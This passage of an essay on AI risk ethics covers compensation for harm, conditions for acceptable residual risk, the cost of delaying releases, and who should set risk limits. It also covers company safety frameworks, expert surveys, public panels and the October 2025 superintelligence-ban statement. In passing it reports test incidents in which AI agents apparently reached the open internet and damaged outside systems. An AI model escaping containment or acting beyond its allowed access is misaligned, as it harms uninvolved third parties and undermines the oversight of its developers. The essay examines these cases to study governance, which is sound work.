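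Compensating victims only when they can prove negligence would leave many of them to pay for the damage themselves. The security firm would have had to show that Anthropic or the partner that built the test should have spotted the open connection, and most of the evidence was in those two companies' records. If the developer owes compensation whenever its agent does the damage, the firm only has to show what the agent did and what the repairs cost. The developer can then recover part of the money from its partner, with which it has a contract.

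Some harms are too small or too scattered for anyone to sue over. The police may have spent a few hours searching their records because of the false tip, and the owner of one of the 15 systems may have spent an afternoon reinstalling software. A fund that pays fixed sums for such work would suit these cases better than lawsuits. But compensation can't replace containment, because it doesn't make private data secret again.

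### Limited, justified and open to revision

Even careful developers will not prevent every incident. Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can fully align an autonomous system with human values, partly because people disagree about those values and change them over time. They therefore ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground, where the builder can't stop children from falling but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

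They set three conditions for the risk that remains after a developer has taken precautions.

- **Limited:** there must be credible limits to the harm. Besides its probability and severity, the developer has to consider how many people could suffer it, how vulnerable they are, whether it can be undone, and whether small risks could add up to a serious one.
- **Justified:** the developer must be able to defend the risk publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. Good sales don't prove that a risk is justified, because the people affected may have lacked information or alternatives.
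- **Modifiable:** the developer must be able to revise its assessment when new dangers appear, and to change or stop the project.

Van Lier and colleagues focus on robots that keep learning, but their definition of a robot also covers systems that act in a virtual environment. The 2026 tests failed the first condition because an agent with hacking skills and an open internet connection has no credible limit on the harm it can do. They failed the second because the security firm had no say in the exercise and got nothing from it, except perhaps a share in any later improvement in AI safety. Anthropic did better on the third condition, because it widened its search, corrected its explanation and changed its tests. The risk was still not acceptable under the proposal, which requires all three conditions.

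The proposal is more useful for finding what is wrong with a project than for deciding close cases. It requires developers to reduce risks "as far as reasonably possible", which leaves as much room for argument as the similar duty in British safety law. Van Lier and colleagues also write that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. It is more sensible to read this as requiring a much stronger justification when nobody can undo the harm than to take it literally, which would forbid ordinary cars and any robot with the slightest chance of killing someone.

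The order of stages in their plan for introducing robots is also questionable. The developer first makes the robot's behaviour reasonably predictable and chooses a suitable setting for it. People then evaluate it in public places before anyone may use it at home. This exposes passers-by, who can't refuse the risk, before the owners who would choose to accept it. There are some reasons to start in public, since public places have witnesses and staff who can step in, and homes also contain children and guests who never agreed to the risk. But it would be better to start somewhere everyone present is an adult volunteer, such as a warehouse staffed by paid testers.

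### Do strict rules cost lives?

People go without a product while developers test it. If an AI system for hospitals would prevent 100 deaths a month, a rule that delays it by a month could lead to 100 more deaths. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody knows which patients the system would have saved.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on what the test might find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would kill 4,000 people before anyone corrected it, and that a month of testing would reveal the fault half the time. Testing then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 4,000 = 200 lives on average, twice the 100 lost to the delay. If the chance of such a fault is only 1%, testing saves 20 lives on average, so requiring it would result in a net loss of 80. The objection is therefore sound against a rule that requires the same long test for every product. Millar and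 Heppner also reject such a rule.

However, the calculation assumes that the system would save 100 lives a month, and a developer usually needs tests to know that. During the pandemic, an untested vaccine might have protected people, done nothing or made them ill. Delay is harder to defend once good evidence exists. Waymo's record on city streets suggests that keeping its robotaxis out of a city would lead to more pedestrian injuries, so in that case strict rules would harm the bystanders they are meant to protect.

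An early release is also easier to justify when the people it endangers are the ones who gain from it. Patients who might benefit from the hospital system are also the ones a fault would kill, so each has reason to prefer whichever policy saves more lives. If the danger falls on strangers who gain nothing, they still have a legitimate complaint even though patients benefit. A developer can avoid some of this conflict by starting with volunteers who have the most to gain, as when seriously ill patients join trials of new drugs.

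Most duties to bystanders cause very little delay. A company can warn a hacked firm or pay for repairs without delaying any product, and it can monitor agents while they work. Poor containment can cause longer delays than good containment. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one of them gained limited access. Checking every connection before a test would probably have taken less time than either the searches or the pause that followed.

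But containment also makes tests less realistic. A model that behaves well in a sealed simulation may behave differently on the real internet, so a developer that never tests it there could miss a fault that later harms many more people. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of this trade-off. For hacking tests, a developer could pay companies to let its agents attack copies of their systems, much as companies already hire security firms to probe their systems for weaknesses. These companies would have agreed to the risk, but the developer would still have to stop the agents from reaching anyone else.

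## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable?

People can't consent to a risk they know nothing about, so someone else decides how much risk they face. For the most powerful AI models, that is usually the developer. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

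One criterion covered outside influence on a company's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Companies earned credit for seeking the public's views in a structured way or for stating when they must get a regulator's input. Almost all of them scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning published research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

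The companies also reveal little about how much risk they tolerate. All of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These definitions specify how bad a disaster would be but not what probability of it is acceptable. A company could adopt OpenAI's definition whether it accepted a 1-in-10 chance of killing 5,000 people or only a 1-in-10-million chance.

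Executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although the board of directors can reverse them. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and another senior officer decide, and a trust outside the board receives their reports.

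The scores measure what companies have published, not what they do. A company may well consult outsiders privately, but then the people exposed to its models have no way of knowing whose views counted. Some of the authors had also helped write the model of good risk management that the criteria are based on.

### What the law leaves to companies

According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. The law therefore holds companies to limits they chose themselves, which gives them a reason to keep those limits vague.

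Europe's elected representatives have made some of these decisions themselves. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the practices that the EU's AI Act bans, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, software that infers workers' emotions. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for managing employees, will have to identify the dangers and estimate their likelihood themselves. For the most powerful general-purpose models, however, the EU's code of practice lets each company choose and justify the risk it accepts, including how far its model may raise the chance of a biological attack.

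The best argument for letting companies decide how much AI risk is acceptable is that they know their models best and can change course quickly. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit a young field that is still learning which precautions work. But companies also profit from releasing models. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that governments don't let makers of food or medicines be the only judges of their products' safety. They find it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to define a dangerous level of ability, whether its model had reached that level, and what to do about it. Companies' knowledge is a good reason to require evidence from them, but not to let them set the limit on risk.

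### Asking everyone

Doctors once made a similar argument, that their greater knowledge entitled them to decide for their patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medicine relied on trust in physicians, often assuming that "doctor knows best", until informed consent replaced that trust during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". Patients can refuse an operation even when their surgeon knows far more about it than they do.

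If developers needed informed consent from everyone their models might harm, each person would have a veto. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes worldwide. Hansson argues that a weaker requirement would not be informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström). A company that consults the public and then overrides some people's objections may have acted fairly, but it has not obtained their informed consent.

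Hansson has two further objections to applying informed consent to large groups. Nobody can identify in advance exactly who will be affected, and people are consulted too late, when they can only accept or reject a finished proposal. Residents who can only vote yes or no on a robotaxi service can't suggest keeping the cars away from schools when classes let out. Hansson thinks informed consent may still work between a company and its individual customers or employees. An accountant can refuse to use an AI agent without stopping anyone else from using it.

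A veto can also harm other people. Cross's 1997 article *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* gives the example of vaccination, where people who refuse may put their neighbours at risk. Similarly, if one resident could stop a city from using AI to detect heart attacks, her veto would protect her from the system's errors but harm patients it could save.

Cross also discusses an example from the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette. The town most likely to accept a toxic waste dump is probably one that badly needs jobs and knows little about the danger, so consent may be easiest to get where it is least free. Cross treats this as a reason to doubt that consent can guide policy, but it is at least as good a reason to check the conditions under which people agreed, as Scanlon's account of choice requires.

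Some philosophers avoid giving everyone a veto by asking what people would agree to instead of what they have agreed to, which *Risk Ethics* calls hypothetical consent. This approach can cover children and people not yet born, who can't give actual consent. But someone has to answer on their behalf, and contractualists, who ask a similar question, disagree even about the risk from drones flying over a city. If a company decided what humanity would accept, it would still be making the decision alone.

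### Who gets counted

Every other method leaves some people living with a decision they opposed. The table shows how the main methods treat four groups that decision-makers can easily overlook.

| Who decides | Minorities | Foreigners | Children | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Protected if the company chooses | Protected if the company chooses | Protected if the company chooses | Protected if the company chooses |
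| Each person, by veto | Fully protected | Fully protected | Adults decide for them | Cannot refuse |
| Majority of the world | Can lose every vote | Have equal votes | Probably no vote | No vote |
| National regulator | Depends on the law | Often outside its duties | Adults speak for them | Depends on the law |
| Expert body | Each life counts equally, but a total can hide who is at risk | Depends on its instructions | Each life counts equally | Depends on whether experts count them |
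| Panel of affected people | Can have reserved seats | Can have reserved seats | Need advocates | Need advocates |

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In his paper on risking everything, he compares advanced AI with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, because both could affect almost everyone on Earth. He thinks AI companies need collective consent even if their plans succeed, since success would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. *Crossed Wires*, an opinion piece in Daily Maverick, calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

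A world vote would treat foreigners much better than national politics does. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so an American election about AI gives most of the people at risk no say. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a supporter of a superintelligence ban, argues that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

Minorities would do less well under a majority vote. If 60% of the world voted yes, 3.2 billion people would face a danger they had rejected or been too young to vote on. A majority could also approve a medical AI system that works well in the most common languages but gives dangerous advice in others. Roughly three people in ten are under 18, and most of them would presumably have no vote. On Bostrom's figures, young people should want superintelligence launched later than old people should, so adult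 voters would tend to choose a date too early for children.

No institution could hold a world vote on AI risk today, and governments that rig their own elections might rig this one too. Campaigns could also distort the result. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo recalled hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and prevent it. A vote that followed a one-sided sales campaign would be poor evidence of informed consent. Even a fair world vote would be practical only for rare and momentous steps, not for deciding whether a company should release a slightly better model.

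### Regulators and experts

A government can make routine decisions about risk and still answer to voters. Britain's limit for major industrial accidents, for example, goes back to a judgement ministers made after Parliament discussed the danger at Canvey Island. A regulator can apply such a limit to each new case, and voters who think it too lax can replace the ministers responsible.

Regulators also make choices that no measurement can settle. As Fry explains, they have to define who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. Fry argues that these definitions reproduce dominant views about whose interests matter and exclude marginalised groups. A regulator that counted only deaths and injuries, for instance, would overlook the harm to a qualified applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. Fry also thinks some dangers from AI are too uncertain to calculate. A legislature can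 still act on them, as the EU did when it banned social scoring.

Cross worries about the opposite problem, that regulators listen to the public too much. He thinks people dread unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones, and compares the dread of new technologies with the fear of immigrants and of young black men. Campaigning also takes time and money, so campaigners tend to be well off. In one of his examples, pressure from environmentalists led to the replacement of long-lasting pesticides such as DDT with others that break down quickly but are more acutely poisonous. The change helped wildlife and the general public but put farmworkers, most of them people of colour, in greater danger.

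Cross contrasts this with the removal of lead from petrol, which he says owed more to science than to public opinion. Lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, and the urban poor, who had suffered most of the harm, had the most to gain. He concludes that policy should rely on scientific estimates of risk, which treat "all lives as of equal concern".

These cases show that popular demands can hurt people with little power, but not that experts will protect them. Cross himself reports that businesses tend to put hazardous waste where residents are least able to protest, and that polluters of minority areas paid smaller penalties. Residents in these places had too little influence over officials. A total that gives every life equal weight can also hide that the same few people bear most of the risk, as in Hansson's example of the Swedish factory.

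Cross's argument is even weaker for advanced AI. Scientists could measure lead in blood, but experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. Experts also aren't always calmer than the public. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, so a committee that ignored public opinion and listened to him might impose stricter rules than voters would.

### What people in AI policy want

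For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set limits for AI. They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network that advises on AI policy, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. Participants rated statements such as "thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
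|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. On a separate question about who should give input, academic institutions scored 1.43, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. Some participants thought the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. Technical knowledge matters for estimating a risk, but much less for judging whether a benefit is worth it. For example, someone who knows nothing about neural networks can still have a reasonable view on whether faster deliveries justify a one-in-a-million chance of being killed.

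The survey shows what people who work on AI policy want, and many of them might sit on the panels they favoured. About a quarter were academics, a fifth worked in civil society, and nearly half lived in the United States or Britain. Still, they had clear reasons to distrust companies: they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44).

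Schuett and colleagues also asked whether risk limits should reflect the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. The average response was almost exactly neutral (−0.02). Participants moderately supported basing limits on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral on average (0.00) about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable.

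Alongside the survey, the OECD ran a public consultation on its website with six open questions. Only 45 people took part, including at least three who also answered the expert survey. Twelve emphasised expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight emphasised public consultation. Anyone could take part, but the organisers publicised it by email, on LinkedIn and on an OECD blog, so the responses are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

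### What a panel could add

Panels can answer Hansson's objection that consent comes too late, because members can suggest alternatives before a company settles its plans. Organisers can also reserve seats for groups that would lose an ordinary vote, such as farmworkers in a decision on pesticides or speakers of small languages in a decision on medical AI. Young people and advocates for future generations could have seats too, though nobody can check whether those advocates represent what future generations would want.

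Whoever picks a panel's members can influence its decision, and the voting rule matters just as much. If the panel must be unanimous, the industry's representative can block any limit, while under a simple majority the reserved seats may not affect the outcome.

A panel should also see both the costs and the benefits of a decision. Cross describes residents of Boulder, Colorado, who feared that overhead power lines caused cancer and wanted the city to bury the lines. The city replied that they could form a special district and pay for the work themselves. Cross takes the episode as evidence that people reject a risk more readily when others pay to remove it. He also cites Howard Margolis, who found that people's judgements become "much more balanced" when they bear the costs as well as the benefits. A panel on medical AI should therefore hear how many patients might die because of a delay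 as well as how many the system might harm.

Several groups can share the decision. Independent experts can estimate the risk, and a panel that includes the people most exposed can say what they would accept and on what terms. An elected legislature can then set the limit, and the company can try to show that its model meets it. Newman and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which independent bodies help choose the thresholds as well as test models against them. Such an arrangement would protect people in other countries only if governments also agreed on limits for risks that cross borders.

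### Reading a poll on superintelligence

Polls are the cheapest way to find out what the public wants, but the wording matters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, released a poll of Americans together with a statement calling for a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives three results:

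- 5% supported what FLI calls "the current status quo of unregulated development".
- 73% wanted robust regulation.
- 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo. If so, he counted people who were unsure, and people who would welcome rapid development under strict rules, as opponents of the race. The 64% figure is much better evidence of support for a ban, although it comes from an organisation that wanted one.

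None of these results establishes an acceptable level of risk. One person may call a system safe if it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and another may be satisfied with one in a hundred. A more useful poll would tell respondents that independent experts expect a new system to cure most cancers but see a 1-in-10,000 chance that it kills everyone, and then ask whether the government should allow it. Giving other respondents different odds or a smaller benefit would show how tolerance depends on each, though people who have never thought about such odds might give unstable answers.

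### The October 2025 statement

The statement that accompanied the poll calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on October 22. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

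Requiring both conditions prevents scientists from imposing a danger that the public rejects, and a popular majority from declaring an uncontrollable system safe. But the signatories did not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or how to measure scientific consensus. If American opinion were enough, a ban could end without the agreement of most of the people at risk.

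One reader who commented on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* objected that no technology has ever met these conditions, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, and suspected they were an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever. The objection is largely right about history, since nobody held a vote before selling the first cars or before the Trinity test.

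But the lack of a precedent doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. A country that came to regret the car could lower speed limits or redesign its streets, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. The conditions also apply only to superintelligence, so companies could still release ordinary AI tools without meeting them. The suspicion that the ban would be permanent is more serious, because an opponent of lifting it could always claim that support wasn't "strong" enough. Governments could address this by announcing in advance what would end the ban, such as a finding by a named scientific body that the risk is below a published limit, followed by votes in national parliaments.

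The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a different objection, that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger. He also doubted that existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

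Ball is right that a country can ban child labour whatever its neighbours do, but that one country allowing superintelligence could endanger all the others. Another participant in the debate replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralised power. Several governments could agree to inspect one another's largest data centres without creating a world authority, though the agreement would depend on their willingness to let the inspectors in.
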